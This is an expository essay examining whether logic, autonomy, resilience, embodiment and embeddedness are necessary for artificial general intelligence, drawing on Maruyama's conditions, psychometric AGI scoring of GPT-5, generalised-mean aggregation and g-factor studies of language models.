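# Logic, autonomy, resilience, embodiment and embeddedness as components of general intelligence

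## General intelligence, language models and the attributes in question

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Authors differ on what that ability includes. Nearly every list includes reasoning, but many authors hold that general intelligence also requires being able to act on one's own, being able to recover when something goes wrong, having a body, or belonging to the world one acts in. *The Conditions of Artificial General Intelligence* (Maruyama, 2020) lists all of these and a few others.

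Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, have made the question concrete. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records research results that such models produced in 2026. One result disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and nine mathematicians then verified the disproof. These models have no bodies, and they usually start work when somebody gives them a task. Whether they lack something essential to general intelligence depends on how the term is defined, and people have used it to mean different things from the start.

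### The term and its definitions

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in practically any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to resemble the brain, be conscious, or have any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application".

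Few people noticed the paper, and AI researchers got the term from another source. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, partly because no real system will ever be totally general, but he preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only years later. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the name for research that aims directly at general intelligence rather than at programs that do one thing well.

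Their book also defined AGI, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition. Under this definition, an AGI can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built, and has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Goertzel and Pennachin therefore require an AGI to have some control over itself, however much work it does, whereas Gubrud counts an attribute only if the work calls for it.

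Definitions have multiplied since, and Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a later contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as technology able to generate $100 billion in profits. A team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety compares models with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored 57%, and much stronger models have followed it. The researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it already knows.

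Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose comparing AI systems on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. Their scheme covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. Embodiment appears only as the ability to produce motor movements, which they group with speech, text and computer control as kinds of output. They do not list resilience as a separate faculty.

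The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, human psychometrics or skill acquisition, and could not be judged under the economic ones without data on how much labour the systems replace. One author did the sorting and scoring, but the basic point does not depend on them, because a test of learning efficiency and a test of profit measure different things. The dispute over whether AGI already exists is therefore partly about what the term means.

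### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers first split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions t, where p is the probability the network gave to xₜ, the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

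A network trained only in this way continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its outputs, and problems with checkable results, such as those in mathematics and programming. The last kind of training rewards chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Many models now also take in images and sound. The parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so a model retains what it picks up in a conversation only while the text of that conversation stays in its input.

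*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a model as a function that takes a context and returns an output. To carry out tasks with many steps, developers wrap the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The result is an agent, a language model run in a loop where it chooses actions, receives the results and continues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook treatment, assigns all the reasoning to the model and the rest of the work to the harness.

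*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness writes the standing instructions and the list of available tools, assembles the conversation so far, and calls the model. If the model returns a final answer, the loop ends. If the model requests a tool, for example to read a file, run a command, search the web or start a subordinate agent, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. It then calls the model again, first compressing the conversation if it has grown too long. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that without the loop, the system answers once and stops.

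The harness can make a large difference to what the same model achieves. Liu compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone with the same model inside Pharos, a harness that Liu's collaborators built to organise many agents like a research group. The task was to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in algebraic geometry that mathematicians had already proved by other means. Without Pharos, the model found no new proof even with expert guidance, but inside Pharos it found one in 20 hours without help. The developers of the harness selected these case studies, so the results show that such gains are possible but not how common they are.

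Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a model together with the software around it, because people use the whole system and its parts are often hard to separate. They find it awkward that this makes the intelligence attributed to the model depend on the software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Whether one tests the model or the whole system matters a good deal for the attributes below. For example, a harness that keeps notes between sessions, reruns failed steps and switches to another model when one keeps failing gives the agent a kind of resilience that the model does not have.

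### The five attributes

Logical competence is the ability to draw valid conclusions by deduction and to infer general rules from observed cases by induction. For example, one can deduce that copper conducts from the premises that all metals conduct and that copper is a metal. Induction can lead to a false rule even when every observation is correct.

Autonomy means acting without step-by-step direction, which is usually all that engineers require. Chen, Abbod and Shieh (2019), in *Integrations between Autonomous Systems and Modern Computing Techniques*, adopt a definition under which a system is autonomous if it reaches given goals, under given uncertainties, without outside intervention, no matter who set the goals. In a stronger sense, an autonomous system chooses its own goals, and in the strongest sense, its goals arise from maintaining itself. Jaeger (2023) reserves this last kind of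 autonomy for living things, on the grounds that they are autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce their own parts and boundary. For example, a bacterium must find food or it falls apart, so finding food is a goal that nobody had to give it.

Resilience is the ability to withstand, recover from and adapt to errors, damage and changed conditions. An agent shows a little resilience when it reads the error message from a failed command and tries something else. Maruyama borrows a definition from the US Department of Homeland Security and applies it to minds as well as bodies, so recovering from a fallacy counts as resilience, just as recovering from an injury does.

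A system is embodied if it has a body with sensors and effectors (parts that act on the world, such as hands or wheels), and that body shapes what the system perceives, does and learns. It is embedded if it is situated in an environment and the two continually affect each other. Embeddedness is deep when the system is part of that environment, depends on it and is changed by it.

Machines can have embodiment or embeddedness without the other, though people often conflate the two because animals have both. In his 1991 survey *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks gives an example of each case, using the word "situated" for systems that respond to the here and now of their surroundings. An airline reservation system is situated because it handles thousands of requests a second and its answers vary as its database changes. But it has no body, and deals with the world only by sending and receiving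 messages. Industrial spray-painting robots of that time had bodies, and their control routines corrected for gravity, but they did not perceive the shape of the object in front of them and went through the same programmed motions regardless.

Chen and colleagues distinguish situatedness from embodiment slightly differently, by the direction of influence. Their example of a system that is situated but not embodied is a monitoring system, which is affected by its environment but does not act on it. Oddly, a language-model agent that edits files and sends emails would count as embodied by this criterion, because it changes its surroundings, while Brooks would class it with the reservation system. Brooks's usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of "body". The monitoring system is situated only in a weak sense, because it does not influence its environment in return. The reservation system comes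 nearer to embeddedness, since each seat it sells alters what it can offer the next customer. Its embeddedness is still shallow, because it would merely sit idle without customers, whereas an animal cut off from its environment would die.

*Situatedness/Embeddedness*, a draft encyclopedia entry by Smith, illustrates the connection between embeddedness and intelligence with an example from the anthropologist Jean Lave. A cook had to make three quarters of a recipe that called for two thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. The cook measured out two thirds of a cup, flattened it into a circle and cut away a quarter. Cutting the cheese left the required half cup, so the cook never had to multiply the fractions. Smith notes that nearly everyone now accepts that thought depends on context in some such way, and that the open question is how far the idea goes.

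### Three things that "AGI needs X" can mean

The claim that AGI needs a body, autonomy or some other attribute can be about meaning, learning or work.

The definitional claim is that an attribute is part of what "general intelligence" means. For example, the first axiom of *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) is that anything intelligent can learn, in the sense of adapting to its environment. No experiment could refute this, because a machine that solved every problem it was given without ever learning would not count as intelligent under the axiom. People can dispute only whether the definition is a good one, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that the choice of definition always reflects what somebody values. Their example for embodiment is the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an average American home and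 make coffee. Some authors have included that test in their definitions of AGI, while a well-known 2023 Google DeepMind framework leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that leaving them out ranks mental work above physical work without giving a reason.

The developmental claim is that X is necessary to acquire intelligence, though perhaps not to keep it, much as a mason needs a wooden frame to build an arch that later stands without one. The claim is empirical, so studies of how children and machines learn can provide evidence for or against it, and a machine that became generally intelligent without X would refute it.

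The practical claim is that X is necessary for useful work, and whether this is true depends on the work. Hands are necessary for plumbing, for example, but not for giving tax advice. Definitions like Gubrud's or OpenAI's make this practical question part of what AGI means, because a system that can do most human work must have whatever that work requires. Whether AGI must have a body then depends on how much of the economy is manual work.

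The case of a person paralysed from the neck down by an accident in adulthood affects the three claims differently. Such a person can go on reasoning, talking and learning, and nobody would say that the accident had removed their general intelligence. This is good evidence against the definitional claim that intelligence includes the ability to move a body. It does not count against the developmental claim, because the person had spent decades walking, reaching and handling things, and may have needed those years to acquire the concepts they still use. The case supports the practical claim for some occupations and counts against it for others, since the person can no longer lay bricks unaided but can still do a great deal of valuable work.

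The example of a paralysed person tests the importance of movement, but embodiment includes more than movement. A paralysed person still has a living body, which breathes, gets hungry, sees and hears. A defender of embodiment can reply that intelligence requires these functions rather than working limbs.

All three claims, in the form that matters here, are about conditions necessary for general intelligence or for the work in question. Showing that an attribute helps is much weaker than showing that it is necessary. Pharos helped GPT-6 Astra find its proof, for example, but that does not show that no model could find one alone. Human beings are of limited use for distinguishing necessary attributes from helpful ones, because they normally have all five. A single clear case of general intelligence without an attribute would show that the attribute is not necessary, whereas cases with it cannot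 prove that it is, however many there are.

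## Which attributes have been proposed, and on what grounds

Maruyama's list is based mostly on an idea about what intelligence is for. Other authors started from the ordinary meaning of the word, or from the tests psychologists give people, and arrived at different lists. The lists also differ in whether strength in one attribute can make up for the absence of another, which matters a good deal for a system that can prove theorems but has no body.

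### Eight conditions for AGI

Maruyama proposes eight conditions for artificial general intelligence (AGI): logic, autonomy, resilience, integrity, morality, emotion, embodiment and embeddedness. Maruyama offers little argument for including logic. A machine could be intelligent in some way without it, Maruyama allows, for example by thinking purely through intuition or emotion, but it would not count as an AGI. Maruyama sees the need for both deduction and induction as a reason to combine machine learning with older, rule-based AI.

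Maruyama argues that general intelligence requires autonomy because creativity is an integral part of intelligence, and a system that only processes what people feed it cannot be creative. Maruyama also argues that people make many everyday decisions with very little information by falling back on their own goals or desires, so an AGI must be able to do the same. In this account, autonomy implies self-awareness and the ability to explain one's actions by one's own reasons, but not consciousness or free will. An AGI could be what philosophers call a zombie, an agent that behaves intelligently without experiencing anything.

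Resilience includes more than recovery. A system has to reorganise itself to recover without outside help, and Maruyama argues that the same capacity allows agents to grow, change their ideas and reproduce. Reproduction counts as an intellectual capacity, at least indirectly, because some problems take longer than one lifetime to solve, so knowledge has to accumulate over generations. This is a reasonable account of human science, but it does not carry over to machines, because a program can run for as long as somebody maintains the hardware, or its stored knowledge can be passed to a successor that it did not produce.

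"Integrity" here means that one system integrates many abilities and can apply them to new kinds of problem, as the human mind does. Maruyama observes that the AI of 2020 could play a variety of board games but could not manage chess boxing, in which opponents alternate between chess and boxing. It also could not pose new problems. Language models still cannot box, but they have since met a large part of this condition, because the same model can translate a poem, write a program and prove a theorem.

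Morality is included because a society whose members ignored it would fall into disorder. Emotion is included because moral judgements may depend on it. David Hume held that they rest on sentiments such as sympathy, while Immanuel Kant held that they rest on reason. If Hume was right, a machine that makes moral judgements needs something that functions like emotion. Maruyama does not decide between the two views and requires only that an AGI simulate emotional judgements well enough to pass a moral Turing test, in which judges infer morality from behaviour.

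Maruyama mentions that other authors have argued for the remaining two attributes, embodiment and embeddedness, but does not discuss their arguments and offers a different one based on survival.

### The argument from survival

The same idea about survival supports most of the other conditions too. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human beings are intelligent because intelligence helped them to survive in competition with other animals.
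2. Intelligence is therefore for survival, and a system that cannot survive is not sufficiently intelligent.
3. To survive, a system must have a body to preserve, must deal with its environment, must recover from injuries and mistakes, and must direct itself, since others would easily kill an agent that could not.
4. An AGI must therefore have embodiment, embeddedness, resilience and autonomy.

Morality belongs to the third step of the argument, because people survive in groups and groups need order. The argument does not include logic, and it is only loosely connected to integrity, through the remark that staying alive requires many abilities at once.

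Maruyama derives two tests from this view. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The "survival Turing test" drops the conversation and equates levels of intelligence with levels of survival, for individuals or groups. The "civilization Turing test" applies only to groups and equates their intelligence with the level of civilization they can form. Maruyama gives no procedure or scale for either.

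Bacteria are a problem for the survival test. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how a bacterium tells toxins from nutrients and swims towards food. Bacteria have done such things for over three billion years, whereas our species is about 300,000 years old. If survival measured intelligence, bacteria would be more intelligent than we are. They also have bodies, live in constant exchange with their surroundings, recover from damage and, according to Jaeger, pursue goals of their own. They therefore have four of the five attributes, yet nobody would call them generally intelligent. This shows that organisms can survive without general intelligence, though the four attributes may still be necessary for general intelligence.

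Counting only survival by means of intelligence would make the survival test circular, because we would need to recognise intelligence before we could apply the test. The civilization test does exclude bacteria, but it measures something other than intelligence. For most of our history, human beings lived without cities or writing, and the people who later built cities did not have better brains. They had more accumulated knowledge and, in some places, better crops. The test also cannot be used to judge whether a particular person or AI system is intelligent.

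A more basic weakness of the second step is that a trait's evolutionary function need not be part of its definition. Birds evolved flight because it helped them find food and escape predators, but an aeroplane flies without doing either. Similarly, intelligence may have evolved because it kept our ancestors alive, but a machine might be intelligent without needing to stay alive. People who depend entirely on others to survive, such as the paralysed person discussed earlier, are further evidence, because this dependence does not make them less intelligent.

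It is also unclear what survival would mean for software. A language model is a file of numbers that lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy. A popular model may have copies in many data centres, which makes it safer from fire or flood than any animal, but people keep those copies because the model is useful, not because it can look after itself. If this counts as survival, a system can pass the survival test without any autonomy or resilience of its own. Anyone who excludes it has to explain why an AGI must survive in the way that animals do, which is the point in dispute.

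Maruyama accepts simulated emotion, consciousness and free will in an AGI, on the grounds that behaviour is enough, but requires a physical body. Maruyama does not consider whether a simulated body in a simulated world would also qualify.

Maruyama concedes that some of the conditions may be too strong and others too weak, and that together they "just give a first approximation". Maruyama also makes the conclusion about bodies explicitly conditional, saying that embodiment and embeddedness are preconditions of AGI if the ability to survive is an integral part of it. Maruyama gives little reason to accept that condition beyond the evolutionary story, so the argument does not establish that general intelligence requires a body by definition. The argument is stronger as a claim about how intelligence develops, because as far as anyone knows, intelligence has evolved only in creatures with bodies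 to feed and protect, and this may not be a coincidence. But engineers produce intelligence in a different way when they train language models.

### Lists based on ordinary usage and on psychology

Jaeger takes a list from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat. It is meant as a minimum for the everyday meaning of "general intelligence", and it has seven items:

- reasoning, especially drawing inferences
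- solving problems
- learning
- using common-sense knowledge
- defining and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what one has learned

This list includes Maruyama's autonomy but not the body or the environment. Jaeger brings those in separately, by arguing that only embodied living things can do everything on the list. Reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be put into formal rules, but in Jaeger's view the other abilities cannot, so a computer, which follows formal rules, can only imitate them. Jaeger considers goal-setting the most important of these, because an algorithm's goals always come from somebody outside it.

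It is hard to say what would count as evidence against this division. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests common sense with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, already earned full marks on that part. Jaeger would say that GPT-4 was imitating common sense, but if imitation can pass every test, the disagreement becomes one about whether general intelligence depends on what a system does or on what kind of thing it is.

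Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence by what a system does, and they take their list of abilities from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many kinds of mental test and analysed which results correlate. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises this work as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten of the broad abilities to AI: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% represents AGI.

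They leave out motor skill and touch because they are interested in the mind, not in how good a system's sensors or moving parts are. That aim is defensible, but they apply it inconsistently. Vision and hearing also depend on sensors, yet they make up a fifth of the score, and remembering sights and sounds earns further points. The exclusion also assumes that general intelligence does not require a body. A system could reach 100% without one, so the score cannot be evidence either way.

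Autonomy is nearly absent from this list too. Planning appears as a small part of on-the-spot reasoning, but it covers working out the steps towards a specific goal, not choosing the goal. The closest thing to resilience is "adaptation", which is worth one point in a hundred. It is the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on one's answers. This requires changing one's mind after a mistake, but not recovering from damage.

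Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence, including brain imaging and studies of patients, and their ten faculties come somewhat closer to Maruyama's conditions. The ten include metacognition, which covers monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions, which cover planning, inhibition and switching between ways of thinking. An agent needs these to notice that it has gone wrong and try something else. Apart from motor control, Burnell and colleagues say little about the body. They give one paragraph to touch, smell and the sense of temperature, which they say would be useful for cooking or manufacturing but are of unclear importance for intelligent behaviour.

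Burnell and colleagues also leave out several attributes that others include. They treat speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total. They class willingness to take risks and agreement with human values as "propensities", meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Maruyama's morality would fall mostly under this heading. The separation seems right to methodical testers of ability, since a clever person can be wicked, but it means that we could not tell from a complete profile of the ten faculties whether a system is safe to use.

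The table below sets out where each list includes the five attributes.

| | Maruyama | Roitblat, as used by Jaeger | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical competence | Yes, deduction and induction | Yes | Yes, within on-the-spot reasoning | Yes, as "reasoning" |
| Autonomy | Yes, with internal goals | Yes, setting one's own goals | No, only planning towards a goal | In part, as self-control and planning |
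| Resilience | Yes, of body and mind | In part, as handling ill-defined situations | In part, as "adaptation" (1 point in 100) | In part, as flexibility and self-monitoring |
| Embodiment | Yes | No | No, left out on purpose | In part, as motor control |
| Embeddedness | Yes | No | No | No |
| How the items combine | All required | All required | Average | A weakness in any one rules out human-level generality |

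Logical competence is the only attribute that all four lists include in full, and only Maruyama's list includes embeddedness. The lists designed to measure AI systems cover less of the body and the environment than those based on biology or philosophy, partly because a written test cannot easily cover them. The two measurement projects' agreement on what to leave out is therefore weak evidence that the missing attributes do not matter.

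### What one zero does to the total

Suppose that a system does very well on most of a list and completely lacks one item. Under Maruyama's scheme it is not an AGI, because each item is a condition. Under an average it loses only a fraction of its marks. GPT-5 is a real example. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it these scores out of 10:

| Domain | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
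| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |

The scores add up to 57 out of 100, even though GPT-5 could not store a single new memory for later use. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the average lets excellent mathematics hide a complete failure of memory, and proposes to replace it with a family of averages called generalised means. To calculate one, choose an exponent p, raise each score to the power p, average the results, and undo the power at the end:

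Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives low scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

For GPT-5 at p = 0.5, we take the square roots of the scores, which are 3, 3.16, 3.16, 2.65, 2, 0, 2, 2, 2.45 and 1.73. Their average is 2.215, and squaring that gives 4.91 out of 10, or about 49%. The geometric mean is zero because one of the scores is zero, and a higher score in mathematics would not change that.

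Fourati reports slightly different figures, starting from 58% at p = 1 instead of the published 57%, and gets 50% at p = 0.5. The geometric mean comes out at 16% instead of zero because Fourati replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶, described as a minimal detectable competence. The 16% depends on this choice. A number a thousand times smaller would give 8%, since the tenth root of a thousand is about 2. The 16% also assumes scores written as fractions of 1. If they run from 0 to 100, as in Fourati's main formula, the same 10⁻⁶ gives about 10%. It would be better to report GPT-5's geometric mean as zero.

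A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 0.9^(1/p), where p is the exponent. That is 90% at p = 1, 81% at p = 0.5, 35% at p = 0.1 and zero at p = 0. The choice of exponent reflects how far one believes that one ability can make up for a lack of another, and the scores do not determine which exponent to use.

Fourati avoids picking a single exponent by averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. But the range is also a choice, and half of it is negative exponents, at which any system with a true zero in one area scores zero overall. In support of the average, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which versions of the model scored 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales have no reason to match.

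Human cases make it easier to judge whether a zero on one attribute should reduce the overall score to zero, though the evidence is mixed. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before the age of two, and later took a degree and wrote several books. With zeros for vision and hearing, her geometric mean on this list would be zero, which is plainly wrong as a measure of her intelligence. She learned language through touch, which the list leaves out. Henry Molaison is a closer match for GPT-5's zero. After brain surgery in 1953 he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. His scores on intelligence tests stayed above average, but he could not live independently. His case counts against the idea that storing new memories is part of what "intelligence" means, but supports the practical claim that a person or machine without this ability can do much less.

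Fourati's argument is therefore strongest where other abilities depend on the missing one. Someone who cannot remember yesterday will struggle with any project that lasts a week, however well they reason. Keller's blindness had no comparable effect on her thinking, because she could get much of the same information in another way.

If we added embodiment to the list as an eleventh domain of equal weight and gave GPT-5 a zero for it, the model's average would fall from 57% to 52%. Its geometric mean would be zero even if its memory were perfect. People who disagree about whether a language model is close to AGI may therefore disagree about whether embodiment belongs on the list, about whether anything else can make up for lacking it, or both.

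Filling a gap has an equally large effect. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 3 out of 10 for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would be 60%, only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

### Scores for later models

Nobody seems to have published such a score for a model released in 2026. As of August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati applied the generalised mean to several models from late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used their results on 17 existing benchmarks rather than on the ten domains.

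Burnell and colleagues would instead report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms in each of ten faculties, with no single total. A system above the human median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. This standard is demanding for people too. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but it must still be below half.

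The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems, because good tests for several faculties did not exist. Burnell and colleagues tried to fill this gap in March 2026 with a public contest that offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes how their team won the prize for executive functions. The five faculties include those most relevant to autonomy and resilience, so we should eventually learn more about those attributes from the contest's results than from older benchmarks.

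One of GPT-5's zeros was for adaptation, the ability to discover an unstated rule from feedback. Newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests a related ability by placing a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where it has to find out how they work and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

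Given these results, the score of zero for adaptation is very unlikely to still be accurate. The score of zero for long-term memory may still be accurate, because retaining reasoning during a game is different from remembering it weeks later.

The AGI Society compiled its report after Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had both suggested that AGI was here, without naming a definition or a test. The report compares the model with tests that researchers have proposed from Turing onwards, and notes that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions. OpenAI reported scores between 41% and 98% on five benchmarks for mathematics and computer work. Their arithmetic mean is 66% and their geometric mean is 63%, so the choice of exponent makes little difference for these abilities. It matters only when the list includes something the model can barely do, and all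 five benchmarks test tasks one can do at a computer.

### Whether AI systems have a general factor

So far "general" has meant broad, but psychologists also use it for a single ability that would underlie performance on many different tests. Charles Spearman proposed this ability, which he called *g*, in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. To measure how strongly the results go together, researchers calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most difference between people. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of those differences.

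Few psychologists dispute that scores on different tests are correlated, but they disagree about why. The cause may be one general capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Alternatively, each test may draw on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. That overlap alone would produce the correlations, and *g* would then be a useful summary that doesn't correspond to any single capacity.

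In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. For 19 models and five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the first component accounted for 90% of the differences in scores. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66% for 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

Language models improve at nearly everything from year to year, so comparing old models with new ones will show strong correlations whatever the cause. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the 90% fell to 77%. Most models also learn from much the same text, and their developers work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The correlations therefore don't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the benchmarks measure achievement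 rather than intelligence, much as a school exam measures what pupils have learned more than how quickly they can learn.

Krakauer also finds signs that the general factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, for 80% over the next six months, and for 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived in September 2024. The last figure is only suggestive, because it comes from four models. Once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, which Krakauer takes as evidence of specialisation. But some negative correlation follows from the method. When all five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, removing it leaves each model with scores that roughly cancel out, and this alone produces an average correlation of about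 −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The correlations that remain positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests that there are at least two partly separate kinds of skill.

These results do not show whether autonomy, resilience, a body or an environment is a component of general intelligence. The benchmarks do not measure these attributes, and the method would have trouble even if they did, because it relies on differences between models' scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, for example, and a test on which every model gets the same score cannot correlate with other tests. A strong general factor can therefore appear even when all the models share a serious weakness.

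## Logic: what language models can now prove and where their reasoning fails

Authors agree on logical competence more than on any other attribute, and in 2020 many of them thought that machine learning alone could not supply it. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, but they still make some elementary mistakes, many of which people make too.

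### Deduction and induction

A deduction is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, then Leo is taller than Zoe. We can work this out without knowing any of these people, and nothing we learn about them could disprove the conclusion without also disproving a premise.

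Induction has no such guarantee. English speakers inferred the spelling rule "I before E except after C" from many words. Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, checked the rule against a trillion words of text. IE is almost four times as common as EI overall, as the rule predicts. But IE is also nearly three times as common as EI after C, in words such as "science" and "ancient", so adding the exception lowers the rule's accuracy from 79% to 75%.

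Training a language model is induction on a huge scale, because the model extracts regularities from text. It was much less obvious that the trained model could do deduction.

### Maruyama's case for combining two kinds of AI

In symbolic AI, which dominated the field until the 1980s, programs manipulate explicit statements using rules a programmer wrote. In statistical AI, which includes language models, programs fit parameters to data. Maruyama gives three arguments that an AGI needs both.

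The practical argument for combining statistical and symbolic AI is that statistical AI is good at prediction and classification, while symbolic AI is good at reasoning and verification. Some programs that combined them had already outperformed the best alternatives, and a symbolic part might also make a system's decisions easier to explain.

The philosophical argument comes from Kant, who distinguished sensibility, through which we perceive objects, from understanding and reason, with which we form concepts and think. Maruyama matches sensibility to statistical AI, which can recognise a cat in a photograph, and understanding and reason to symbolic AI. A rational being needs all of these faculties, so an AGI would need both kinds of AI.

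Physicists developed general relativity from general principles and quantum theory from experimental data. The scientific argument is that an AGI should be able to do science in both ways. Maruyama assigns the work from principles to symbolic AI and the work from data to statistical AI.

The Kantian and scientific arguments both give reasons to think that an AGI must be able to perceive and to reason, but it does not follow that it needs a different kind of program for each. Our brains do both with neurons. Maruyama's conclusion also requires the premise that a system trained on data cannot learn to reason from principles, which is close to what Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig disagreed about.

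### Chomsky and Norvig

At a 2011 symposium at MIT, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who call a statistical model successful merely because it approximates the data. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in an essay. He takes Chomsky to hold that such models may be useful but give no insight, and that people form sentences by applying rules to structures, not by consulting a table of probabilities. Norvig answers that useful predictions are evidence that a model has got something right. He adds that listeners must use probability to work out the most likely meaning of noisy and ambiguous speech.

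Part of the dispute is mathematical. In the sentence "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", a model that predicts each word from the previous few cannot determine whether "fiddle" or "fiddles" is correct if enough copies of "ever" separate the verb from "she". Norvig accepts this but points out that the limitation applies only to one simple type of model. Current language models can use any word in their input, so they do not have this problem.

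Norvig also points out that every deterministic model is a probabilistic model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. A system that outputs probabilities can therefore follow a rule of logic exactly. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on text leads it to do so.

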